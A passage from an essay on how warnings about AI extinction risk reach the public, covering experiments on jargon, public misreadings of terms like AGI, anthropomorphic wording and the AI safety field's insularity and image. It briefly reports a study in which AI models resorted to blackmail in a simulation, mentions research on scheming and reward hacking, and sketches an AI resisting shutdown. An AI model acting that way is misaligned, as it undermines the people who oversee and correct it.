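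The public also might not choose the priorities that the critics expect. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought everyday harms were more likely than existential ones, which suggests that the public would put everyday harms first. But most Americans in the autumn Quinnipiac poll were also concerned about human survival, so an assembly might well include extinction among its priorities without prompting from MIRI.

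MIRI and its critics agree more about who should decide which risks count than their arguments about hype suggest. The 2023 letter said that decisions about powerful AI should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and colleagues agreed, and said these decisions should not be left to academics either. MIRI's argument from consent also implies that everyone should have a say. But MIRI wants people to decide after hearing its warning, and usually offers them one answer to endorse. If it sponsored an assembly instead, it would have to publish the recommendations even if the members thought wage theft was more urgent than extinction.

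## Whether technical language puts people off

Members of a public assembly would need to understand what specialists were telling them before they could weigh extinction against wage theft. Specialists are usually advised to avoid jargon, the words that a particular group uses and few outsiders understand. Most of the experiments behind this advice concern subjects other than AI risk, such as surgical robots and floods, and they only partly support it. Jargon makes a text feel harder and can make readers feel unwelcome. It can also make a weak explanation seem better than it is, so people explaining a complicated danger may be tempted to use it.

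### Robots, cars and printed tissue

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, asked 650 American adults from an online panel to read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Each paragraph gave context, explained how the technology worked and described possible risks. About half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest read versions in simpler words. In an example from Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020), the technical version described a surgical robot working through "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the plain version described programming that made its movements "more precise and less shaky".

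Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me". These ratings measure processing fluency, or how easy a text feels to take in, rather than how much of it a person understands. On a seven-point scale, fluency averaged 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without.

Half the participants could also see a definition of each technical term by moving the mouse over it. The definitions used the same words as the plain version, but they made no detectable difference to fluency. Bullock and colleagues concluded that jargon causes trouble even when readers understand it. That is plausible, but they did not measure comprehension, and readers had to stop and look for the definitions. So the experiment shows that optional pop-up definitions don't help much. It is weaker evidence about explaining a term in the same sentence, where readers can't miss the explanation.

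The researchers also proposed a chain of effects. A difficult text leaves an unpleasant feeling, which readers blame on the subject. They start to silently argue with the text or feel pressured by it. The researchers call both reactions resistance. Readers who resist a text about a new technology then see the technology as riskier.

Their statistical model puts a number on each step. Plain wording raised fluency by 0.73 points. Each extra point of fluency went with 0.30 points less resistance, and each extra point of resistance went with 0.51 points more perceived risk. Multiplying the three gives the effect of plain wording along the whole chain:

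0.73 × (−0.30) × 0.51 = −0.11

Plain wording lowered perceived risk by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and jargon raised it by the same amount. By the same kind of calculation, plain wording raised support for the technologies by 0.08 points.

Jargon changed how risky people thought the technologies were by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Bullock and colleagues call this effect large because their model accounts for 20% of the variation in perceived risk, but that figure covers the whole model, including the strong link between resistance and risk. Only the first step was an experiment, because the researchers controlled who read jargon but not who found the text easy or resisted it. Someone who already disliked self-driving cars might have found the paragraph both tiresome and unconvincing. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure the later steps are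 causal.

Using more jargon to warn people about a technology would be a mistake, even though jargon made the technology seem more dangerous in this result. The extra worry came from readers who resisted the text, for example by agreeing that "The scientific messages were not very credible". Readers' distrust may make a technology look worse when the text introduces it, but should make the danger look smaller when the text is a warning.

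### Jargon in warnings

We can check this with a later experiment that used texts about dangers. In *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) recruited 393 Americans online between 24 March and 4 April 2020, as most states were going into lockdown. Each participant read about COVID-19, flood risk or the government's policy for national emergencies. Half read versions in which the main paragraph contained 20 technical terms.

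Jargon lowered fluency by 0.47 points for the flood text and 0.74 for the policy text, but had no detectable effect for the COVID-19 text. By making the policy text harder to read, jargon reduced its credibility by 0.22 points and the perceived risk to society by 0.14. The flood text showed a similar but weaker pattern.

Two results complicate this. People who found a text harder to read rated their own chances of being affected as higher, although they rated the risk to society as lower. And among people who found the texts equally easy to read, those who had read jargon rated the message 0.35 points more credible and the risk 0.33 points higher. If we add this direct effect on credibility to the effect through ease of reading, jargon made the flood and policy texts more credible overall, by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points. This sum is rough because the researchers estimated one direct effect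 for all three topics. Still, the total matters most to communicators, because they can't hold constant how easy readers find a text.

Shulman and Bullock think urgency explains the COVID-19 result, because people who badly want information will put up with difficult words. They admit that readers may instead have already known those words, since the news was full of the pandemic. They tested only one set of messages, and they raised the payment from $0.80 to $2.00 partway through to recruit people faster. Participants who were paid more found the texts harder, for reasons nobody could identify.

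If urgency matters most, someone alarmed by Jacob Coxon's resignation post might read through AI terms that would have put them off a year earlier. If familiarity matters most, only words that appear in headlines become easier to understand, so "superintelligence" might become safe to use while "corrigibility" stays obscure. Most American voters still ranked AI well below the cost of living in October, so the average reader is probably more like someone reading about floods than someone reading about COVID-19 in March 2020.

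Some technical words may also do less harm than others. In another experiment, 209 people read a news article about a lung cancer drug, with or without terms for research methods such as "random assignment" and "ecological validity". The terms made no significant difference to how easy the article felt to readers as a whole, perhaps because many people meet such words at school. Liberals found the version with the terms harder, while conservatives did not. The experiment had few participants and used only one article, so the political difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a small overall effect.

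### Readers who decide it isn't for them

*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, by Hillary Shulman and the same colleagues, analyzes what the 650 people who read about surgical robots said about themselves. Those who had read jargon were less interested in science, thought they were worse at it and felt less qualified to discuss it. Defining the terms didn't help here either. The researchers traced the lower interest to a weaker sense of identification with the science community. Shulman told Ohio State University that difficult words are "a signal that tells people that they don't belong".

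This loss of confidence matters more for AI risk than a small change in perceived danger does. MIRI argues that everyone has a right to weigh in on superintelligence, and its critics also want the public to have a say. Someone who finishes an article feeling unqualified to discuss the subject is likely to leave it to the experts. The finding has limits, though. Participants described themselves minutes after reading three paragraphs, and a brief loss of confidence may not keep anyone away from a public meeting.

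Something similar may happen in offices. *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency, Self-Efficacy, and Information Seeking* (2025) tested how jargon affects employees' confidence and their intention to seek and share information, and found negative effects. The experiment did not test legislative staff, but they would have the same reasons to keep quiet. An assistant who doesn't want to admit not knowing what "evals" are may not ask, and is then unlikely to pass the briefing on to a colleague.

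Technical terms that make outsiders feel excluded may help young researchers gain standing in their field. Shulman told the science writer Chris Woolston that junior researchers, especially graduate students, often use such terms to prove that they belong. The communication researcher Ayelet Baram-Tsabari told him that one of her students had gathered anecdotal evidence that some women in science feel particular pressure to do this because they fear that accessible language would hurt their careers.

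Even researchers who try to be clear don't always notice the jargon they have left in. *Measuring mumbo jumbo* compared transcripts of academic talks, scientific TED talks and announcements of the discovery of a particle like the Higgs boson. It found that scientists used less jargon with general audiences than with their peers, but the jargon they kept was not always less obscure. An AI safety researcher could easily do the same, cutting "mesa-optimizer" from a talk but keeping "alignment" because it no longer sounds technical to them.

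### Why jargon can make a bad explanation look good

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) found that jargon can make people more satisfied with an explanation, at least when the explanation is poor. This makes it harder to advise against jargon than if it only put people off. The paper reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants in total.

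One topic was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. A plain but circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light comes out as electromagnetic waves. Most readers don't know what a charged lepton is, so they learned very little from it, but they still found this version more satisfying.

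The researchers also wrote better explanations. A minimal explanation gave part of the mechanism, and a complete one described every step. In the complete explanation of the candy, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that the candy absorbs and gives off as light. Every participant read three explanations of each type, on different topics: one in plain words, one with jargon added and one with jargon replacing some of the plain words.

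The table shows how much jargon changed the ratings, compared with the plain text, on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Type of explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68* | +0.40* | −0.10 | −0.48* |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31* | −0.60* | −0.94* |
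| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39* | −0.55* | −0.83* |

Jargon helped only the circular explanations. Adding it to better ones made them harder to follow and no more satisfying, and replacing plain words with it made them less satisfying as well as harder to follow. Adding jargon to circular explanations raised their average satisfaction rating from 2.81 to about 3.5, still below the 4.40 for complete explanations in plain words, which gave an actual mechanism. These averages come from separate groups of participants, so the comparison is approximate.

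Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice a gap in a circular explanation and assume the jargon fills it. To test this, they asked participants how many gaps an explanation had. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, which accounted for much of the gain in satisfaction. The author's apparent expertise doesn't seem to explain the gain, because jargon made the author seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations but raised satisfaction only with circular ones.

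Even made-up jargon made circular explanations more satisfying to readers. In an explanation of how food waste produces greenhouse gases, for example, the researchers replaced "hydrolysis" with the invented word "dryholysis". The effect also appeared when they presented the explanations as social media posts.

The illusion weakened when people had to use the explanation. In one experiment, participants tried to answer a follow-up question that only the complete version would have prepared them for. In another, they wrote their own explanation. Both tasks made people less satisfied with circular explanations that contained jargon. In a group who had written relatively good explanations after reading jargon, 78% of the explanations did not include it.

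AI warnings can have the same problem. A newcomer learns little more from "advanced AI is dangerous because of the alignment problem" than from "advanced AI is dangerous because it might do dangerous things", but the technical version sounds as though somebody has worked out the details. A listener may feel that it makes sense and still be unable to repeat the argument to anyone else. Holden Karnofsky wanted listeners to understand the danger well enough to defend the idea in an argument, which these listeners could not do.

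The candy experiments do not show how long the satisfaction lasts or whether it changes what people do. They also relied on readers assuming that the jargon was genuine and relevant. Someone who already suspects AI companies of hype may treat "recursive self-improvement" as a sales pitch, not as something that fills a gap in the explanation. Lombrozo doesn't want people to distrust every technical word. She told Horizons in *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) that "in many cases, jargon can be a good cue to expertise".

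### Can a text be too easy?

Some researchers worry that plain language can make readers overconfident. Readers who find a text easy may feel able to judge the science without an expert's help, even though the text leaves out most of the information they would need. Researchers call this the easiness effect. It could lead someone to accept or dismiss the risk of extinction from AI after reading two clear paragraphs.

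Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon. Avoiding jargon did not make readers overconfident or make the author seem less expert, but it did make the author seem more honest and better intentioned. For campaigners accused of hidden motives, that may be the most useful benefit of plain wording in any of these experiments.

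According to the University of Cologne, however, an experiment by Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) found that simplified video summaries of research did produce the easiness effect, even among viewers who had been told about it in advance. Both results could be right, because turning research into a simple video involves leaving things out, whereas avoiding jargon can mean changing only the words. If so, a writer can safely replace "corrigible" with a plain phrase but should be more careful about cutting the reasons why experts disagree.

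Jargon may also have a useful side effect. Cruz and Lombrozo found that it made people more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. That is sensible for a question about candy, on which physicists would largely agree, but less helpful for AI, where the answer would depend heavily on whether the reader asked Yudkowsky or Bender.

### Alignment, AGI, superintelligence and p(doom)

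The experiments so far tested words such as "laparoscopy", not the vocabulary of AI risk. Readers who don't know "laparoscopy" are aware that they don't, but some AI terms are ordinary words that readers may misunderstand without realizing it. People associate "alignment" with car wheels or politics, for example, and someone who hears that a company is working on alignment might reasonably think it is trying to get its departments to agree.

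The clearest evidence of this kind of mismatch comes from AIMS, a survey of American adults described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). In 2023, researchers asked a nationally representative sample how many years it would take to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and superintelligence, without defining the terms. Among those who did not answer "never", the median estimate was two years for AGI, but five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

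Specialists would find that order very strange. They argue about the exact definition of AGI, but most use it for a system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a person, and such a system could hardly arrive three years before human-level AI. Respondents may have taken "general" to mean something like "general-purpose", which would describe the chatbots they had just started using. This is a guess, because the survey did not ask what they thought the term meant. The medians may also come from slightly different groups, if a different number of people answered "never" to each question.

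If that guess is right, people who heard a campaigner warn in 2023 that AGI might be only a few years away would have thought the forecast unremarkable, or even slow, and the campaigner would have mistaken their calm for complacency. The survey is now three years old, and the autumn's news may have taught people what specialists mean by AGI. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to define the term.

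The name of a technology may also affect how capable it seems. AIMS respondents rated AI systems in general 67.1 out of 100 for thinking analytically, while a separate sample rated large language models, the technology behind chatbots, 57.7. The survey defined large language models as "algorithms", which may have made them sound less like minds. But its definition of AI in general included robots and systems that might exist only in the future, so the two samples were also rating different things.

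The same survey shows that researchers can ask about alignment without using the word. Respondents rated how capable large language models were of "maintaining human-safe goals" (45.7 out of 100) and "upholding human values" (42.2). Averages near the middle could mean that people disagreed or that they didn't know. Either way, these questions were probably clearer than one about how well aligned the models were.

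Superintelligence is easier to explain because one sentence is enough. ControlAI's home page explains it in a sentence, and critics faulted MIRI's advertisement for not doing so. Without that explanation, a viewer may picture an unusually clever assistant, which sounds pleasant.

People in the field use p(doom), short for "probability of doom", to mean their personal estimate of how likely AI is to end in catastrophe. The term is both obscure and vague. The notation comes from mathematics and makes the number look like a measurement. "Doom" could mean extinction, a permanent loss of control or something milder, and no time period is specified, so two people who both give 20% may be predicting very different things. Evan Hubinger's estimate in September was much clearer because he named both the outcome and the period, so people knew what he was predicting, whatever they thought of his tone.

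### Does it matter if AI sounds like a person?

Plain descriptions of AI often use verbs that normally apply to people. For example, a writer may say that a system "wants" a high score instead of saying that it "optimizes a reward function". Critics argue that this anthropomorphic language makes AI seem more capable than it is and takes responsibility away from the companies that build it. Gebru and colleagues objected to the 2023 open letter partly for this reason.

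*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes readers' opinions. The researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science through the online platform Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles, and answered more questions. The researchers excluded people who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 participants.

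Four groups read fairly neutral explanations of either large language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The researchers prepared a human-like version and a more mechanical one for each technology. In the mechanical version, a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it, and people use the system instead of the system acting by itself. For example, the human-like wording that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" was replaced with nobody fully understanding "the mechanisms behind them".

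A fifth group, of 97 people, read a packet of warnings that the researchers called Doomsday. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic study in which AI models resorted to blackmail in a simulation. The researchers included this group to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

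They measured 13 outcomes, including who was to blame when AI caused harm, whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, and whether humans might lose control. They calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined both technologies, the data for 12 of the 13 outcomes fit the hypothesis that human-like language had no effect about 4 to 9 times better than the hypothesis that it had one. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

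The table shows how average answers changed on three of the outcomes, each measured on a five-point scale. A positive number means people became more favorable about AI's effect on society, more confident in safety testing or more worried about losing control.

| Text | Effect on society | Safety testing | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
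| Language models, mechanical | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, mechanical | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Warnings | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The warnings clearly changed opinions about society and safety testing. Their effect on worry about losing control is harder to judge because the researchers asked different questions before and after. The earlier questions included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones included the claim that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the questions changed. Hou and colleagues compared the warned readers' answers only with their earlier ones and found the result inconclusive. But agreement fell less among the warned readers than in any other group, which suggests that the warnings made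 them more worried about control than they would otherwise have been.

The results did not support the critics' claim about responsibility. Readers of the human-like versions were no more inclined to blame the AI system itself and no less inclined to blame its developer. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than this aspect of its style.

However, the evidence for no effect is weaker than the count of 12 out of 13 suggests. Bayes factors depend on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one, and here they expected about half a point on a five-point scale. In their analysis of language models alone, seven of the 13 outcomes favored no effect. When they repeated that analysis expecting effects half as large, only two did, and the other 11 were inconclusive. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large effect from one reading, but it could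 have missed a small one. Years of headlines about what AI "wants" might also have a larger effect than a single reading.

The researchers also asked participants to describe a conversation with a chatbot, and used another AI model to count human-like phrases. Participants used more of these phrases after reading the warnings. The researchers call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor they report, about 2.7, is below their own threshold for even moderate evidence.

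For people who warn about AI, the experiment's largest gap is that it included no mechanical version of the warnings, which had only one version while the neutral explanations had two. So it is still possible that "the system resists being switched off" frightens people more than a drier description of the same behavior, or that it reminds them of science fiction and makes them dismiss it.

### One warning in two versions

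An invented example shows what a writer has to decide. This is roughly how someone in the AI safety community might summarize the danger for a colleague:

> Without a solution to alignment, AGI trained by reinforcement learning could develop misaligned goals through goal misgeneralization. Instrumental convergence implies power-seeking, and recursive self-improvement could then yield a superintelligence that is not corrigible. My p(doom) is 20%.

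The same warning for someone outside the field might read:

> AI companies train their systems by rewarding good results on practice tasks. A system can learn to pursue something slightly different from what its makers wanted, and the difference may not show until people rely on the system. Almost any goal is easier to reach with money and computers, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off, so a capable enough system might gather resources and resist shutdown. If it also helped design better versions of itself, the result could soon outperform people at almost everything, and people might be unable to stop or correct it. I think there is about a one in five chance that this kills everyone or leaves people permanently unable to control their own future.

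The main benefit of the plain version is that readers can disagree with a particular step. They might ask why the company's tests wouldn't catch the wrong goal, or why people couldn't simply cut the power. A newcomer couldn't think of these good questions from the technical version. The technical version may even satisfy some readers more, because "instrumental convergence" sounds like a law of nature that settles the matter.

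Rewriting a warning in plain language also helps the writer. To replace "p(doom)", they have to decide what counts as doom, and may then notice that they still haven't given a timeframe. The plain version shows how many steps in the argument are uncertain, since each has its own "can", "may" or "might". That could make the warning less frightening, but it reflects the argument more accurately.

The plain version is about three times as long as the technical one, and it is less precise. Goal misgeneralization means that a system behaves well in training but turns out to pursue the wrong goal in new situations. The plain wording would describe reward hacking, in which a system games the measure used to train it, equally well. Researchers treat these as separate problems that may need different fixes, so an official drafting rules for safety tests would need to know which one the writer meant.

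Readers also lose the terms they need to look up the research. A parent deciding whether to worry may not need them, but a legislative assistant writing a memo would. A writer could keep one or two terms for the assistant and define them in the text, for example by calling the better version of the system "a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms people at almost everything". None of these experiments directly tested that compromise, though it avoids the weakness of pop-up definitions.

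The plain version does make the system sound more like a person, because it says the system can "pursue" a goal and "resist" shutdown. A writer could instead say that training sometimes produces software whose outputs lead toward results nobody intended. Critics of anthropomorphic language would prefer that wording, but it explains much less clearly to newcomers why such software would be hard to stop. Human-like wording had no large effect on readers of neutral explanations, so the clearer verbs seem worth keeping until someone tests their effect in a warning.

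Before publishing either version, the writer could ask a few people outside the field to read it and explain the danger in their own words. Cruz and Lombrozo used almost the same task to weaken their participants' false sense of satisfaction. A reader who can only say "it's to do with alignment" has not understood the warning, even if they found it convincing.

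## Whether the field's culture and image limit its reach

A warning in plain words can still fail because of who gives it. Critics often say that the AI safety community is a bubble, that its members are all alike, and that outsiders find them arrogant. People tend to run these complaints together, but each describes a separate problem that could weaken a message in its own way:

- Insularity is a matter of how the community works. Its members mostly talk to, hire and take criticism from each other. They may not notice a weak step in an argument that everyone around them accepts, and they get little practice at explaining it to people who don't.
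- Homogeneity is a matter of who belongs. A field of mostly young men from a few universities may not know what worries other people, and most listeners will never hear the warning from somebody like themselves.
- Perceived elitism is a matter of how outsiders see the community: as privileged, as looking down on them or as wanting to decide for them. Someone who believes this may reject a warning before considering it, whether or not the belief is fair.

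The field could solve one of these problems without solving the others. Recruiting more women from LessWrong would make it less homogeneous but just as insular. If its most famous donor went to prison for fraud, its image would suffer even if it were open and diverse.

### What insiders complained about

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and asked whether the community had made any big mistakes. Nine said it relied too much on abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Eight said it was too insular. The complaints are related, because a long argument with no experiments behind it needs critics who don't already share its assumptions. The researcher Alex Turner thought people had put too much trust in loose analogies and had not looked for ways to test their theories.

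Of the eight who complained of insularity, two wanted a better relationship with AI ethics, two wanted more contact with universities, two thought the field ignored other disciplines, and two disliked jargon such as "p(doom)". Ajeya Cotra thought some groups, including MIRI, had been too secretive about their results, which kept outsiders from criticizing them. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, suspected that the insularity was deliberate, and recalled people complaining that too many stupid newcomers were joining.

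The interviewees who complained about insularity were well inside the community, knew the field well, and had little to gain from criticizing it. But McLean counted only who raised each point, so we don't know whether the other nine agreed. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* also objected that the interviewees were culturally close to Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder.

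The interviews can't show whether insularity reduced support for the field, because the interviewees are insiders, who know how they work but not how listeners react. The interviewees also disagreed about what to say to the public. Four thought some people were pushing views that were too extreme or weird, while David Krueger thought people were too scared to say that AI might take over.

### Forum posts and suspicious academics

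Many safety researchers publish long posts on LessWrong, often without sending the work to a journal or conference. Krueger asked some of them why, and according to Transformer they gave three reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. The first reason suggests that these researchers are insular.

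The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors once they have earned the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Academics who want to object to a post therefore have to join a community first, which some don't want to do. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger wrote that some claims LessWrong had endorsed led established researchers to place its users on "mount stupid", where people know very little but are very confident.

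The habit can damage the research as well as its reputation. Some language researchers complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a model do, kept rediscovering existing methods. Another group worried about studies of scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims. They pointed out that most of these papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors, who already expected superintelligence soon. They compared this to the 1970s, when researchers who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what the apes did.

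In December 2023, members of the House science committee from both parties criticized the field's research in a letter to NIST, the federal agency then setting up an AI Safety Institute. They wrote that its findings were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from answering expert critics, and they asked NIST to award research money transparently (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2023). This is only one letter, but it is much better evidence than an insider's guess because the signers oversaw the agency that would fund the research.

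The criticism may be out of date. Readers of Transformer replied that most graduates of MATS, a leading training program, now publish at major conferences, and that another program recruits through LinkedIn advertisements. Ordinary peer review in computer science also works poorly, since some overworked reviewers pass papers to ChatGPT. Most machine learning researchers post their papers online before peer review. Other researchers know how to find, read and cite those papers, whereas a forum post may assume that the reader has read ten earlier ones.

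### What a small community is good for

The best defense of the field's insularity is that for a long time nobody else would discuss AI risk. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* called the insularity "essentially a trauma response" to two decades of being ignored by scientists. People who already accept that superintelligence is possible can discuss what would follow from it without defending the premise every time. Journal reviewers who considered the premise absurd would have rejected the whole discussion.

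The community also worked on some problems before they became respectable. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, an ally of effective altruism, told POLITICO for *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023) that groups such as Open Philanthropy began building a policy network on AI risk nearly ten years earlier, when the subject "wasn't on anyone's radar". Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, made a similar point about pandemics, which critics had called speculative before COVID-19. Critics are often right to call something speculative, though, and people remember the cases where they were wrong.

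Small groups are also fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Another researcher said that he has to vet a stranger before hiring them, while hiring someone he already knows is "just so much easier".

All of this supports insularity much more for developing ideas than for spreading them. A group that only has to convince people who share its premises never learns which premises outsiders will question. The reason for sheltering unpopular ideas has also weakened now that heads of AI companies discuss them on the news. Even the commenter who blamed the scientific establishment admitted that they hadn't really understood how research worked until they attended a machine learning conference.

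### Do other AI researchers know the arguments?

If the community mostly talks to itself, people elsewhere in AI should be unfamiliar with its ideas. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He got 111 responses, and 87 people reached the final third.

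Respondents reported how well they knew several terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The figure was 33% for the alignment problem and 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

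The survey's abstract wrongly says that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, when 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so the share who had heard of it was 37% plus those who had "only heard of" it. Quoting the abstract therefore understates how familiar AI researchers were with the concept.

Not knowing these terms may not be unusual, either. Forty-three percent of respondents were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a basic concept in the theory of machine learning. And 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, so some of them must have accepted the idea without knowing what safety researchers call it. The survey may therefore have measured the spread of the community's vocabulary better than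 the spread of its ideas.

The people who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field also found that 15% of people who knew about scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of people who didn't know about it. But probably only about 20 people who knew about it answered the question, so 15% would be about three people.

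Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, which is the deficit model applied to experts. Causation could just as easily run the other way, since people who think the danger is absurd have no reason to read about it and frightened people might read a great deal. Joining the AI safety community could also make people both more worried and more familiar with its vocabulary. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those had taken part in the fellowship program that funded the survey. The safety researchers' average answers to later questions are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them got that far.

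The survey also included a small experiment that provides weak evidence against Field's explanation. Each participant read one of four texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment, an older essay about dangerous technologies, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed participants' opinions much, and the warnings had no clearly larger effect than the WIRED article. With about 20 people per text, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and five minutes of reading is too little to learn a field. But some skeptics had evidently understood what they read. One complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization".

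Safety researchers were less familiar than other respondents with some standard machine learning concepts, which may help explain why academics don't always take them seriously.

### Who belongs to the field

No good census of AI safety researchers seems to exist, so critics usually rely on figures for effective altruists. A 2024 survey of the movement found that 68.8% of respondents were male, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32.4 (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The movement also includes people who work on malaria and animal welfare, and many AI safety researchers don't belong to it.

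Most of the other evidence is observational. Transformer described the crowd at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white, and found few women in the field's technical roles. POLITICO reported that effective altruists in Washington often came from privileged backgrounds and top universities. The field's research is concentrated in London and the Bay Area.

The field's shortage of women looks like a missed opportunity. Seismic's 2025 survey found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, so the field has few members from the group more likely to agree with it. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded an accelerator for people making videos about AI safety, doubts that a field without people from poorer countries can find solutions that benefit them, asking, "Like, how do you know how I feel?"

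Frazier (2024) argues in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the community's range of countries and professions makes it hard to dismiss as "an insular and exclusive bunch". But he defines membership by shared concerns, and his examples include journalists who discuss AI's risks and biologists who have echoed some of the community's worries. A community defined that broadly is bound to be diverse, but the people who set its research priorities and hand out its grants could still be very similar to one another.

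The claim that homogeneity limits the field's reach rests almost entirely on testimony. Transformer, which makes the claim, concedes that there are "no hard numbers" showing that a more diverse field would find it easier to pass AI regulation. Scientists are also disproportionately male and highly educated, yet most Americans trust them to act in the public's interest. Homogeneity probably has more effect on what a community chooses to talk about. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told POLITICO that he believed people in the industry who warned of existential threats were sincere, but he wondered why so few of those lobbying him also wanted to regulate biased facial recognition.

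### Effective altruism's reputation in Washington

Effective altruists funded and staffed much of early AI safety, so critics often equate the field with effective altruism. Effective altruism's reputation suffered badly when its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was exposed as a fraud.

By late 2023, Open Philanthropy was paying for AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices, including all three Senate offices that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had asked to look into AI. POLITICO's sources found the newcomers strange. The biosecurity researcher Nancy Connell called the movement a "cult" and said she could recognize members because they went by three initials, as Bankman-Fried did. Others brought up shared houses and polyamory. These remarks were about the movement's culture and had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

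Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, made the more serious complaint that the technology world does not often select for diversity. He also worried that most Americans didn't realize AI was already sorting their job applications. But he said he was concerned about "those existential things" too, so the field's image had not stopped him from listening.

POLITICO relied heavily on skeptics, and several spoke anonymously because they feared losing money from funders linked to effective altruism. Their anonymity makes their accounts harder to check. Their fear is also a sign of insularity, since people who are afraid of a field's funders will criticize it less. Roel Dobbe, a systems safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, gave his name and said he had stopped describing his work as AI safety because "it's a tainted word now".

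Republicans joined the attack on effective altruism in September 2026, after several company leaders called for slower AI development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and David Sacks described groups linked to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). The administration mainly argued that AI safety policies would let China get ahead.

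Left-wing writers also attacked the movement, for almost the opposite reason. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) argued that its excesses were far worse than the "doomerism" Trump complained about. People who worry about AI can be just as critical. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) objected that the movement was too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. The movement does have ties to these companies. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had links to the movement.

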